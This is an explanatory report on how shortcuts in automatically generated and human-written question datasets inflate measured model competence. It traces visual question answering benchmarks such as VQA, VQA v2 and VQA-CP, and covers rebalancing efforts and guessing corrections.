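# How automatically generated question datasets distort conclusions about model competence

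## What are automatically generated questions, and what is a shortcut?

An automatically generated question set is a test whose questions, answers or wrong options come from a computer program or language model instead of being written one by one by people. Researchers have used such sets since at least the mid-2010s to measure how well AI systems read, interpret images and recall facts. A model's score is usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and readers treat it as a measure of the ability the test is named after, such as reading comprehension or spatial reasoning. But a model can score well without that ability if the questions contain a pattern that gives the answers away. The score can be too low if the generating program makes mistakes that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Companies and governments also use question sets to judge whether a model knows enough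 about biology or cyberattacks to help someone cause serious harm, so both kinds of error can have consequences outside research.

### Five ways to produce questions in bulk

One method is to delete a word from a text and ask a model to supply it. If the summary of a news story reads "Divers recovered the bell of the Marigold", a program can change it to "Divers recovered the bell of X", and the model must find X in the full story. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) did this with the bullet-point summaries that CNN and the Daily Mail publish alongside their articles. Their program replaced one entity at a time (a person, a place, a disease) with a placeholder, producing roughly a million questions from about 310,000 articles.

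Photo collections often come with captions, which a program can turn into questions. "A girl is feeding a goat" becomes "What is the girl feeding?", with the answer "goat". *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (Ren, Kiros and Zemel, 2015) introduced COCO-QA, a dataset built this way. The program parses the caption's grammar, splits compound sentences, changes "a" to "the", replaces the object with "what" and moves "what" to the front with the verb. Similar rules produce questions about number, colour and location. The dataset contains about 118,000 questions, all with one-word answers.

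Templates need structured annotations, meaning a machine-readable list of what a scene contains. If the list for a room has four chairs and a lamp, a program can turn the template "How many ___ are in this room?" into "How many chairs are in this room?" and read the answer off the list. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors. Most of the questions came from templates, and people wrote only the route-planning questions and reviewed the rest. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) generated the pictures too, as arrangements of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each of its templates pairs a wording with a small program, such as "keep the red objects, then count them", which produces the answer when run on the scene data. Ninety families of templates gave nearly a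 million questions.

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are called distractors, and a machine can write just those. For example, a person writes "Which planet has the shortest year?" and the answer, Mercury, and a language model adds Venus, Mars and Jupiter. MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of the widely used exam collection MMLU, has distractors written by a language model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found an MMLU-Pro question about the change in an element's atomic number. The official answer was "zero", and the model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. A test-taker who knows the physics sees two correct answers and loses the point for choosing "does not change".

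Finally, a language model can write the whole item from a document. Given a manual with the line "Rinse the filter after every 40 hours of use", it might write "How often should the owner rinse the filter?" and offer 10, 40, 100 and 400 hours as options. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the past day's news. It prompts GPT-4.1 to pick out recent facts from an article and write a question, an answer and distractors. It then prompts the same model to check the questions, and discards those that refer to "the article", lack a clear date or identify people vaguely. *YourBench* (2025) builds tests from a user's own documents. Its prompt lists possible question types, from factual to counterfactual and false-premise, and instructs the model to skip promotional text and stray hyperlinks.

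### Why evaluators use them

The most obvious reason to generate questions automatically is that it is cheap. Li and colleagues' pipeline wrote 2,350 questions for $2.48 and checked them for another $1.73, less than a fifth of a cent per question in total. More elaborate items cost more, but still little. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a cost of about $515 for 1,854 tasks, which one model designed from 84 book chapters and another verified. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that their synthetic test queries cost under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for the expert-written queries in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. They also say that GDPval's queries are better, because they demand more of a model and more closely resemble actual work products.

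Automatic generation can also supply questions in large numbers. The first phase of the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles that experts designed by hand to resist guessing, had 60 questions, while neural networks of that period needed tens of thousands of examples to train. A more recent reason is the need to replace fixed tests, which Zheng (2026) notes in *BenchBench* saturate quickly (the best models all score near the top), can leak into training data and are expensive to refresh. Templates also give researchers more control, and allowed Johnson and colleagues to sample their questions so that the answers within each family were roughly evenly distributed.

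Short answers are also easier to grade. A program can compare a letter or a single word with the answer key, while a paragraph needs a judge. Ren and colleagues restricted COCO-QA to one-word answers partly for this reason. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) attributes the popularity of multiple choice among teachers and AI developers largely to easy scoring.

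Automatically generated questions can be clear and have correct answers. Four graduate students judged 92% of a sample of 200 OKBench questions clear, and another four found every answer in a smaller sample correct. But a clear question with a correct answer can still be guessable, and neither panel checked for that.

### Shortcuts and their relatives

A shortcut is any pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Johnson and colleagues compare models that exploit one to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. For example, Hermann and colleagues collected the Daily Mail headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". Filling in "cancer" from general knowledge is a shortcut if the test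 is meant to measure whether a model can read the accompanying article, but not if it is meant to measure general knowledge.

For questions about images, the familiar shortcut is the language prior, the answer that a question's wording makes likely before anyone sees the image. People tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures that show snow, so "snow" is probably correct even without looking at the picture. An annotation artifact is a pattern that a dataset's writers create through the way they work and that reveals the answer. For instance, a quiz writer may make the correct option longer and more carefully qualified than the others.

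Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, so the model may simply recall an item. Developers mostly keep their training data private, so Balepur and colleagues searched the web instead for exact or near-exact copies of questions. They found copies of 47% of the sampled questions from TruthfulQA, a human-written test about common misconceptions, and none for HellaSwag, an older test with machine-generated options. Writing new questions every day protects against contamination but not against shortcuts, since a question from this morning's news can still have an obvious answer.

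*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the shortcuts in visual tests into two kinds. Statistical shortcuts are regularities in a particular dataset. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and a model can learn this pattern from training questions made from the same templates. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from what a model learned in its general training. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the video because refrigerators are similar in height.

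The distinction affects how well a score predicts performance in other settings. A habit of answering "2" is useless in a building where rooms hold seven chairs, but knowing the usual height of a refrigerator is still useful there, even though it doesn't require seeing one. A designer can balance the counts, but rebalancing answers doesn't help with objects that barely vary in size. For those, Brown and colleagues suggest dropping the questions or finding more unusual examples.

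### Leaving out part of the input

Researchers look for shortcuts with partial-input tests, in which they remove a necessary part of the input and measure how often the model still answers correctly. On a visual test, they withhold the image or video, and the resulting accuracy is the blind score. On a multiple-choice test, they can withhold the question and show only the options, which gives the choices-only accuracy.

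Either number needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is the chance level, the accuracy expected from picking an option at random, which is 25% with four options. Yang and colleagues also report what a model would score by always giving the most frequent answer for each type of task, which is harder to beat when some answers are much more common than others. Ren and colleagues had used a similar rule for COCO-QA, where answering "two" to every question about number was right 36% of the time.

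Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer choices from three multiple-choice datasets, without the questions. This choices-only accuracy beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 33 percentage points. An example in *BenchMarker* suggests how. The options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, which is a good part of the intended reasoning. Success without the question also doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has one, as *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) points out.

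### Correcting a score for guessing

A little algebra shows how much a shortcut can distort an estimate of competence. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, and its guesses succeed at rate *g*. Its score *S* is then

*S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and therefore *k* = (*S* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

If a model scores 70% on 100 four-option counting questions and guesses at random when it can't work out the answer, *g* is 25% and *k* is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. It works out 60 answers and gets 10 of the other 40 right by luck. If half of the correct answers are "2" and the model says "2" instead of guessing at random, *g* rises to 50% and *k* falls to 0.20/0.50, or 40%. The model still scores 70%, but it works out a third fewer answers.

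Examiners have long used this correction. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers, and k the number of options per question. For the random guesser above, this is 70 − 30/3, again 60. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, use the same model for medical exams with five options and state that it leaves out partial knowledge and informed guessing.

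The formula assumes that guessing succeeds equally often on all the questions the model does not know. This is a strong assumption, as the example with the "2"s shows. A model that falls back on "2" gets all 50 of those questions right whether or not it knows the answers. Its other 20 points must come from the 50 questions with different answers, so it knows 20 of those. We can't tell from the score how many of the "2" questions it knows, so the true *k* could be anywhere from 20% (if it knows none of them) to 70% (if it knows them all). It is 40% only if the model knows the "2" questions at the same rate as the others.

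Partial knowledge also complicates correcting for guessing, as the Educational Testing Service's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* recognised long before language models. One OKBench question, which human reviewers rejected for relying on old information, was "When was George Foreman born?", with options in 1949, 1974, 2009 and 2011. Anyone who remembers that Foreman was already boxing in the early 1970s can rule out three of the four without knowing his birthday. Frary considers "correction for guessing" a bad misnomer, partly because of such partial knowledge. The corrected number is not the score a person would have earned if guessing had been impossible. It is better to treat *k* as a rough estimate that depends on what one assumes about *g*.

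### Who wrote the questions

Some of the strongest evidence about shortcuts comes from questions that people wrote. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) collects many such findings. For example, in SQuAD, a reading test with questions written by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), more than 90% of the questions require only one sentence of the passage. Human-written questions also vary in quality. In the *BenchMarker* audit, questions from student exams broke fewer rules of good question-writing than questions written by crowdworkers or machines.

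A result about human-written questions shows that a fault can occur, but not how often a template or a language model produces it. A template that favors one answer repeats that flaw in every question it generates, while a crowd of writers has many different habits. This report therefore notes who or what wrote the questions behind each result below.

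## How did researchers learn that visual questions can be answered without the image?

Researchers first measured the problem on questions that people had written. *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014) introduced DAQUAR, one of the first datasets for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Five in-house participants wrote 12,468 questions with answers about photos of indoor scenes, such as "What is on the refrigerator?" and "How many chairs are there?". Malinowski and Fritz had in mind a kind of visual Turing test, in which a machine would show that it understood a scene by answering people's questions about it. They also made a separate set of questions from templates, but the results below are for the human-written ones.

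A year later, in *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a neural network on DAQUAR. The network received a numerical summary of the photo along with the question. It got 19.43% of the test questions right, compared with 7.86% for the 2014 system and 50.20% for people. A version trained on the questions alone scored 17.15%. On a reduced test with 25 images and 37 kinds of object, the best scores were 34.68% with the photos and 32.32% without.

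So the photos added only about two percentage points. The paper's main result was that the network had doubled the previous best score. But the version without photos had more than doubled it too, even though the 2014 system had correct object labels for every photo.

### Why the network beat people who couldn't see the photos

Malinowski and colleagues also asked people to answer the questions without the photos. These people got 7.86% right according to the paper's text, or 7.34% according to its results table. Either way, the network did more than twice as well from the same questions.

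The network had an advantage over the people, who had only their general knowledge of rooms. It had learned from 6,794 training questions by the same writers and could pick up which answers they tended to give. In a longer version of *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016) tested some very simple rules based on the training answers. Always answering "2", the most common answer, scored 4.97%. Sorting the questions into five types, such as colour and count, and giving the most common answer for each type scored 11.35%, which beats the people. Looking up each test question in the training set and giving its usual answer there, or no answer if the question was new, scored 15.44%. At least that share of the test questions therefore repeated a training question almost word for word.

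Strict grading explains part of the gap. The main score required the writer's exact words, so a person who answered "box" when the writer had put "carton" got no credit. But on a more lenient measure that accepts close synonyms, the question-only network still outscored people, 22.80 to 13.17.

In 2015 the researchers interpreted the network's habits as a form of common sense. Some of these habits fit that description, since kettles often sit on stoves. The 2016 version added that others had little to do with common sense, such as answering "11" to "How many bottles are on the desk?". The network answered "6" to "How many burner knobs are there?" because that was the only answer to this question in its training data, where it belonged to a different photo. People's low score also counts against the common-sense interpretation, because people should have done at least as well as the network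 if common sense explained its result.

### The VQA dataset

A much larger dataset had the same problem as DAQUAR, whose five writers might just have had unusually strong habits. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photos of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Crowdworkers wrote three questions for each photo. The researchers described a robot that could recognise objects, places and facial expressions, and asked the workers to "stump this smart robot" using only questions that required the image. Ten other workers then answered each question, and a model earned full credit for any answer that at least three of them had given.

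These precautions did not prevent guessing. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%, and giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 37.54%. A network that received only the question reached 50.39%. Adding the photo raised this to 57.75%.

People scored 83.30% with the photo and 40.81% without it. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues concluded from the lower score that common sense is not enough for the task and that visual information is critical. That was a fair conclusion about people, but as with DAQUAR, people without photos were the wrong comparison for a network that had learned from hundreds of thousands of questions and answers.

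Accuracy also varies widely by question type, which the averages don't show. The table shows accuracy in percent for people and for a simpler network from the same paper.

| Question begins with | Network, question only | Network, with photo | People, question only | People, with photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there | 86.5 | 86.4 | 72.5 | 96.4 |
| How many | 43.8 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 86.3 |
| What color | 33.4 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 86.1 |
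| What animal | 23.1 | 59.7 | 17.7 | 92.5 |
| What sport | 38.0 | 81.1 | 17.9 | 95.6 |

The photo made almost no difference to the score on "Is there" questions and slightly lowered it on "How many" questions, but it more than doubled the score on questions about sports and animals. So the network used the photo when the general look of the scene showed the answer, but did about as well without it when it had to find or count particular things.

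### How looking at a picture shapes the questions

The question-only network could do this well because the first few words of a VQA question often predict the answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". The second figure depends on how one counts, and *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) puts it at 31% of the training answers. The answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock". A model that answers "yes" whenever a question begins "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions without reading the rest.

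Some of these patterns reflect the world. Bananas, for example, are usually yellow. But the answer to "Is there a clock?" is nearly always "yes", even though most photos don't contain a clock, because the workers could see the photo while they wrote their questions. Someone who sees a clock tower may ask about it, but someone looking at a beach is unlikely to think of clock towers. Researchers call this visual priming bias.

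A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 10 photos in 1,000 show a clock tower, and that half of the people who see one ask whether there is a clock tower in the picture. That produces five questions with the answer "yes". If one in 1,000 of the people looking at the other 990 photos asks the same thing, that adds about one question with the answer "no". The answer is then "yes" five times out of six, although only 1% of the photos contain a clock tower. In general, if a share *p* of the photos contains the object, and people ask about it at rate *a* when it is there and at rate *b* when it isn't, the share of "yes" answers is

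*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Choosing photos more evenly would not remove the bias. If half of the photos had clock towers and the asking rates stayed the same, 99.8% of the answers would be "yes".

If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink when the people asking can't see the picture. For *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) collected questions this way, also about COCO photos, by pairing crowdworkers in a live chat. One worker saw the photo, while the other saw only a one-sentence caption and asked questions to imagine the scene better. "Yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61.40% in VQA by their count. The drop is large and in the predicted direction, but this was not a clean experiment, because the workers also had a different goal from the VQA workers, who were trying to outwit a robot.

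### Did the models actually ignore the picture?

A question-only network shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that also receives the photo might not use it. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) therefore studied three networks that received both the photo and the question. One was a basic design, one used attention (which gives more weight to certain parts of the photo), and one had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, a public competition on the dataset.

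In one experiment, the researchers gave each network the photo and the first word of the question, then gradually added the rest. Halfway through the question, the basic network had settled on its final answer for 40% of the questions, the attention network for 49%, and the challenge winner for 45%. For example, the basic network answered "2" after "How many" and kept that answer through the rest of "How many different directions are the benches facing?". The workers' most common answer was 3, but "2" earned 90% credit because three of the ten workers had given it.

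The experiment shows that the networks often didn't need the later words of a question, but it can't show that they ignored the photo. Half of a question can be enough for anyone who sees the photo. A person looking at a man on a lawn might also answer "grass" after reading only "What type of surface".

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested the use of the photo more directly by taking 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 different photos and checking whether the networks' answers changed from photo to photo. The basic network gave the same answer for at least half of the photos on 56% of these questions. The figure was 42% for the attention network and 40% for the challenge winner, so the better networks responded more to the photo. A repeated answer can also be correct, since workers asked "What covers the ground?" only about snowy scenes. The 56% therefore includes both questions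 where the network ignored the photo and questions that always had the same answer, and the study does not separate the two.

The researchers point out that the behaviour is in a sense "correct", because training rewards a network for reproducing the statistics of its data. But it leads to errors when a scene is unusual. In one test photo the safety cones were green, but similar questions in the training data had the answer "orange", and the basic network got it wrong. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) later introduced a test for this weakness, VQA-CP, in which the usual answers differ between the training and test questions.

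Guo and colleagues examined the wrong answers models gave to "how many" questions and found that most were "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most common answers in the training data. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) describes newer models with better vision that still sometimes estimate quantities from what is typical instead of counting.

### What researchers had to take back

Before these checks, it was natural to treat a VQA score as a measure of how well a model understood pictures. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues estimated that their best model performed "as well as a 4.74 year old child". They had asked crowdworkers how old a person would need to be to answer each question, and weighted these ages by the model's accuracy. The average age was 8.98, and 4.74 is about 53% of that, so the estimate appears to be little more than the model's accuracy multiplied by nine years.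 By the same calculation, a model that received no image but answered half of the questions correctly would get an estimated age of about four and a half.

Batra and Parikh, who had helped build VQA, soon co-wrote the main papers that exposed its language priors. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) showed in *Yin and Yang* that always answering "yes" was right for 68% of the yes/no questions, and that a network given only the question was right for more than 78%. They warned that such biases can give a false impression of progress towards understanding images. A year later, Goyal and colleagues wrote of an "inflated sense" of what models could do, and built VQA v2, a rebalanced version of the dataset.

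Researchers therefore could no longer assume that an accuracy near 60% meant that a model understood 60% of what people asked about pictures. We can roughly estimate the difference by using the question-only score as the guessing rate *g* in the correction formula from the previous section. With *S* = 57.75% and *g* = 50.39%, *k* is 0.0736/0.4961, or about 15%. For people with the photo, the same calculation gives 66%. The 15% depends on the formula's assumptions about guessing, but it suggests that the raw scores, 58% and 83%, made the model look much closer to people than it was.

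Comparisons between models became doubtful too. By mid-2016, the top nine entries in the VQA Challenge were within five points of each other. A gap that small could come from better use of the questions' wording, and the overall score alone couldn't rule this out.

At least one network did use the images to some extent, though, since its score on sports questions rose from 38% to 81% when it received the photo.

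### Shortcuts that need the picture

For several years, work on this problem focused on question wording, but a model can also take a shortcut that uses the photo. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for such shortcuts in the training data of VQA v2, whose questions also come from people. They reduced each example to the words in the question, the objects a detection program found in the photo, and the answer. A second program looked for combinations of words and objects that often occurred with the same answer. It kept a combination as a rule if it appeared in about eight or more examples and predicted the answer at least 30% of the time.

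The search found about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them combined words in the question with objects in the photo. One rule gives the answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photo contains a racket. It was correct for 98% of the 667 training examples it covered, but it fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the photo shows a racket in front of a soccer field. A model that only followed the rules scored 42.26% on the held-out validation questions, close to the 44.12% scored by a network given only the question.

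A question-only test can't detect shortcuts that combine words in the question with objects in the photo, because the model never sees the objects. Dancette and colleagues found 31 validation questions that contained the words "what", "this" and "sport" and whose photos showed a skateboard. Two models that received the photos answered "skateboarding" every time, including the four times when it was wrong. The question-only network never gave that answer and mostly said "baseball".

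To measure how much models rely on such rules, the researchers collected 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. UpDown, a widely used model, scored 63.52% on the full validation set and 33.91% on these exceptions. Part of the drop probably has other causes, since the exceptions more often involve unusual scenes and rarer answers. The skateboard mistakes are more direct evidence that the models followed the rule, but there are only four of them.

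Whether the racket rule counts as a shortcut again depends on what the test is meant to measure. Recognising a racket is a visual skill, so the rule is a legitimate way to pass a test of object recognition. But the rule is not enough for a test of whether the model understands which part of the scene the question is about, as the soccer field example shows.

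## Did rebalancing the answers remove the shortcuts?

Rebalancing changes a dataset so that the wording of a question no longer predicts its answer. For questions about images, some researchers added images that give the same question a different answer, while others re-sorted existing questions so that common answers in the training data became rare in the test. Both changes made guessing from the wording less successful, but shortcuts remained, and many methods raised their scores on the re-sorted test without getting better at using images. Except where noted, people wrote the questions in these experiments.

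### Editing a scene to flip the answer

Zhang and colleagues started with yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, which are much easier to edit than photos. They showed crowdworkers a scene with a question and its answer, and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. The answer was then "yes" for one scene and "no" for the other, so it could not be predicted from the question's wording alone.

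Before balancing, a network that received only the question scored 78.90%, and the best network that also received the scene scored 79.20%. With balanced training and test data, the question-only network fell to 63.33%, slightly below the 63.85% scored by always answering "no". (Both are above 50% because the scoring gives partial credit when people disagree about an answer.) The best network with the scene scored 74.65%, so adding the scene now raised the score by 11 points instead of 0.3.

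The researchers also tried a stricter test, in which a network got credit only if it answered correctly for both scenes in a pair. A question-only network gives the same answer for both scenes, so it scored zero. The best network scored 9.84% when trained on the unbalanced data and 34.73% when trained on the balanced data. Tossing a coin for each scene would get both right 25% of the time, so even the better result is modest.

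About a fifth of the balanced test scenes still had no counterpart with the opposite answer. The clip-art library had no rain, for instance, so nobody could change the answer to "Is it raining?" from "no" to "yes". In other cases a worker edited the scene, but the people who then answered the question did not give the intended answer.

### Pairing photos in VQA v2

Workers can't easily change what a photo shows, so Goyal and colleagues had them look for a second photo instead. For each question in the original VQA dataset, a program found the 24 photos most similar to the question's original photo. A worker saw these with the question and its answer, and picked a photo for which the question made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the photo. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photo. The resulting dataset,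 VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of a question and a photo.

Suppose the question "Who is wearing glasses?" has the answer "man" for one photo and "woman" for another. A model without the photos receives the same input both times, and a single answer can be right for at most one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the model says "man" with probability *p* and "woman" with probability *q*, its expected accuracy on the pair is (*p* + *q*)/2, which can't exceed one half.

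The limit for the whole dataset is a little higher, because workers could not find a second photo for 22% of the questions. For every 100 original questions, 78 gained a second photo, making 178 items. An image-blind model could get at most one item right in each of the 78 pairs, plus all 22 unpaired items, which is 100 out of 178, or 56%. Pairing therefore limits the blind score but doesn't bring it close to zero.

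The table shows accuracy in percent for three networks. The attention network and the challenge winner use designs that Agrawal, Batra and Parikh had studied.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | Attention network | 2016 challenge winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.21 | 57.09 | 60.36 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.40 | 50.31 | 54.22 |
| Balanced, similar size | Balanced | 41.47 | 51.88 | 56.08 |
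| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.01 | 54.57 | 59.14 |

All three networks lost six or seven points when the test changed, which Goyal and colleagues took as confirmation that the networks had been exploiting language priors. But part of the drop may have occurred because the paired photos look alike and are harder to tell apart. The challenge winner's lead over the question-only network is a better measure of how much the photo matters, and balancing increased it by only a few points. The lead was 12.2 points on the original data, 14.6 after training on a similar amount of balanced data, and 16.1 with the full balanced set.

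Scores on complete pairs were again much lower. After training on balanced data, the attention network answered correctly for both photos in 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%. It still gave the same answer for both photos in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%.

Some of the old biases remained. Always answering "yes" still scored 61% on yes/no questions in the new test. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the second photo was the same as for the first. The 22% of questions without a second photo included some of the most predictable ones, such as "What color is the banana?", because workers rarely had a photo of a banana that wasn't yellow.

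### Changing the usual answers between training and test

Another limitation of VQA v2 is that its training and test questions still have similar answer patterns. If "2" is slightly more common than other counts in training, it is also slightly more common in the test, so a model scores higher by learning this. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* avoids this with VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), a test that divides the existing questions and photos so that the answer patterns differ between training and test.

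A program first groups questions that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white", while a question about a dog whose color is "black" goes into another. It then assigns each whole group to either training or the test. It also tries to ensure that words needed in the test appear in training, so that a model has a chance to learn what "black" means. In the version built from the first VQA dataset, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training, and "skiing" is the most common in the test.

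The reasoning behind the split is that a model that answers from the image should recognise black in a test photo even if white was the usual answer in training. Both halves contain the same kinds of photo, so a drop in accuracy can't come from unfamiliar types of image.

In the version built from VQA v2, the question-only network's accuracy fell from 43.01% to 15.95%. SAN, a widely used attention network, fell from 52.02% to 24.96%, and the 2016 challenge winner fell from 59.71% to 36.33%. Giving the most common training answer for each question type scored 8.76%, and would have scored zero if the people who answered the questions had always agreed.

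The same researchers built GVQA, a model meant to rely less on these habits. It separates recognising what is in the photo from deciding what kind of answer the question needs. For "What color is the dog?", one part finds the dog and lists concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry". This part never receives the opening words "What color is the", so it can't learn which answer usually follows them. Another part works out that the answer should be a colour, and a third combines the two to give "black". For yes/no questions, GVQA picks out the concept in the question, such as "shorts", and checks whether it has recognised that concept in the photo.

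GVQA scored 31.30% on the newer version of VQA-CP, compared with 24.96% for SAN, on which it was based. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, it rose only from 21.74% to 22.14%. A coin toss gets about half of yes/no questions right, so SAN's 38.35% came from repeating training answers that no longer applied, and a model could gain more than ten points just by no longer repeating them. GVQA did worse than SAN on the ordinary VQA v2 questions, with 48.24% against 52.02%, as its designers expected, because memorising the usual answers helps a model on ordinary data.

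### Guessing the opposite

VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to overcome language priors, and scores on it rose quickly. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most of these methods benefited from exploiting how the test had been made. Within each type of question, answers that were common in training tended to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A model could therefore do well by favouring answers that had been rare in training.

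They demonstrated this with a program that ignores the photo and reads only the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer followed those words in training, then picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to its count. Suppose the answer to "Is there a" questions is "no" 90% of the time in training and "yes" 90% of the time in the test. Guessing at the training frequencies would be right 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The program instead answers "yes" 90% of the time, so it is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

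On the real test, the program scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, compared with 72.78% and 31.12% for the best published methods in the comparison. It got almost nothing right on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers, but its overall score of 31.81% was still slightly higher than GVQA's.

A second demonstration blocked an ordinary trained network from giving its first-choice answer, so it usually gave the opposite answer to yes/no questions. Accuracy on these questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%. On questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers had not changed, accuracy fell from 79.45% to 44.12%.

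Two common practices could lead researchers to build a program that guesses the opposite of the usual answer, though few intend to. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so most researchers used the test itself to choose settings such as how long to train. They were then likely to pick settings that suited the reversed answers. They also checked performance on ordinary questions only after retraining the model on VQA v2, whose more even answers leave little to reverse. Teney and colleagues showed how much this retraining can hide, using a simple method that penalises a network for giving the right answer when it receives the wrong photo. At one setting, the method raised the VQA-CP score from 38.82% to 55.37%. The same network lost more than ten points on held-out questions with the original answer pattern, but the loss appeared to be less than three points after retraining on VQA v2.

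Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) used a penalty of the same form in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, raising the best VQA-CP score from 49.50% to 57.59%, one of the large jumps on that benchmark. They paired questions with random photos during training and lowered the network's confidence in the correct answer for those pairs. This is reasonable, since a network shouldn't be confident about a dog's colour when the photo shows only a kitchen. But the penalty also teaches the network to avoid common training answers, and the VQA-CP score doesn't separate the two effects.

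Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful if researchers test the same trained model on both kinds of data and focus on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, which are much harder to guess. A milder setting of their own penalty raised the score on those questions by about two points and lowered it slightly on ordinary data. They took this as a sign of real improvement.

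### Looking at the wrong part of the photo

Other methods used data from people to guide which parts of a photo a network relied on. HINT used maps of where people looked when answering a question, and trained a network so that those regions had the most influence on its answers. SCR did something similar with regions identified from people's written explanations. Both raised scores on VQA-CP by eight to ten points, apparently because the networks now based their answers on the relevant part of the photo.

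In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation by giving the methods bad guidance. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so the network learned to focus on the regions people had ignored. In another they assigned the scores at random. The gains should have disappeared if they came from looking in the right place.

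| Guidance during training | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The same network without either method scored 40.1%. All versions therefore gained about eight or nine points, and the differences between good and bad guidance were not statistically significant.

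Shrestha and colleagues suggested that anything added to training that made the network fit its training data less closely would also make it forget the usual answers, which helps when those answers have changed. Accuracy on the training questions had indeed fallen, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. To test this, they replaced the guidance with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applied to only 1% of the training data, this penalty gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

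Human guidance did have some effect on which regions the networks relied on. By the researchers' measure, correct answers relied on a relevant region more often after training with relevant regions than with irrelevant or random ones. But even after training with relevant regions, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's relied on one. The researchers still thought that training networks to use relevant regions was worth pursuing, and recommended generated datasets in which the relevant region is known for every question.

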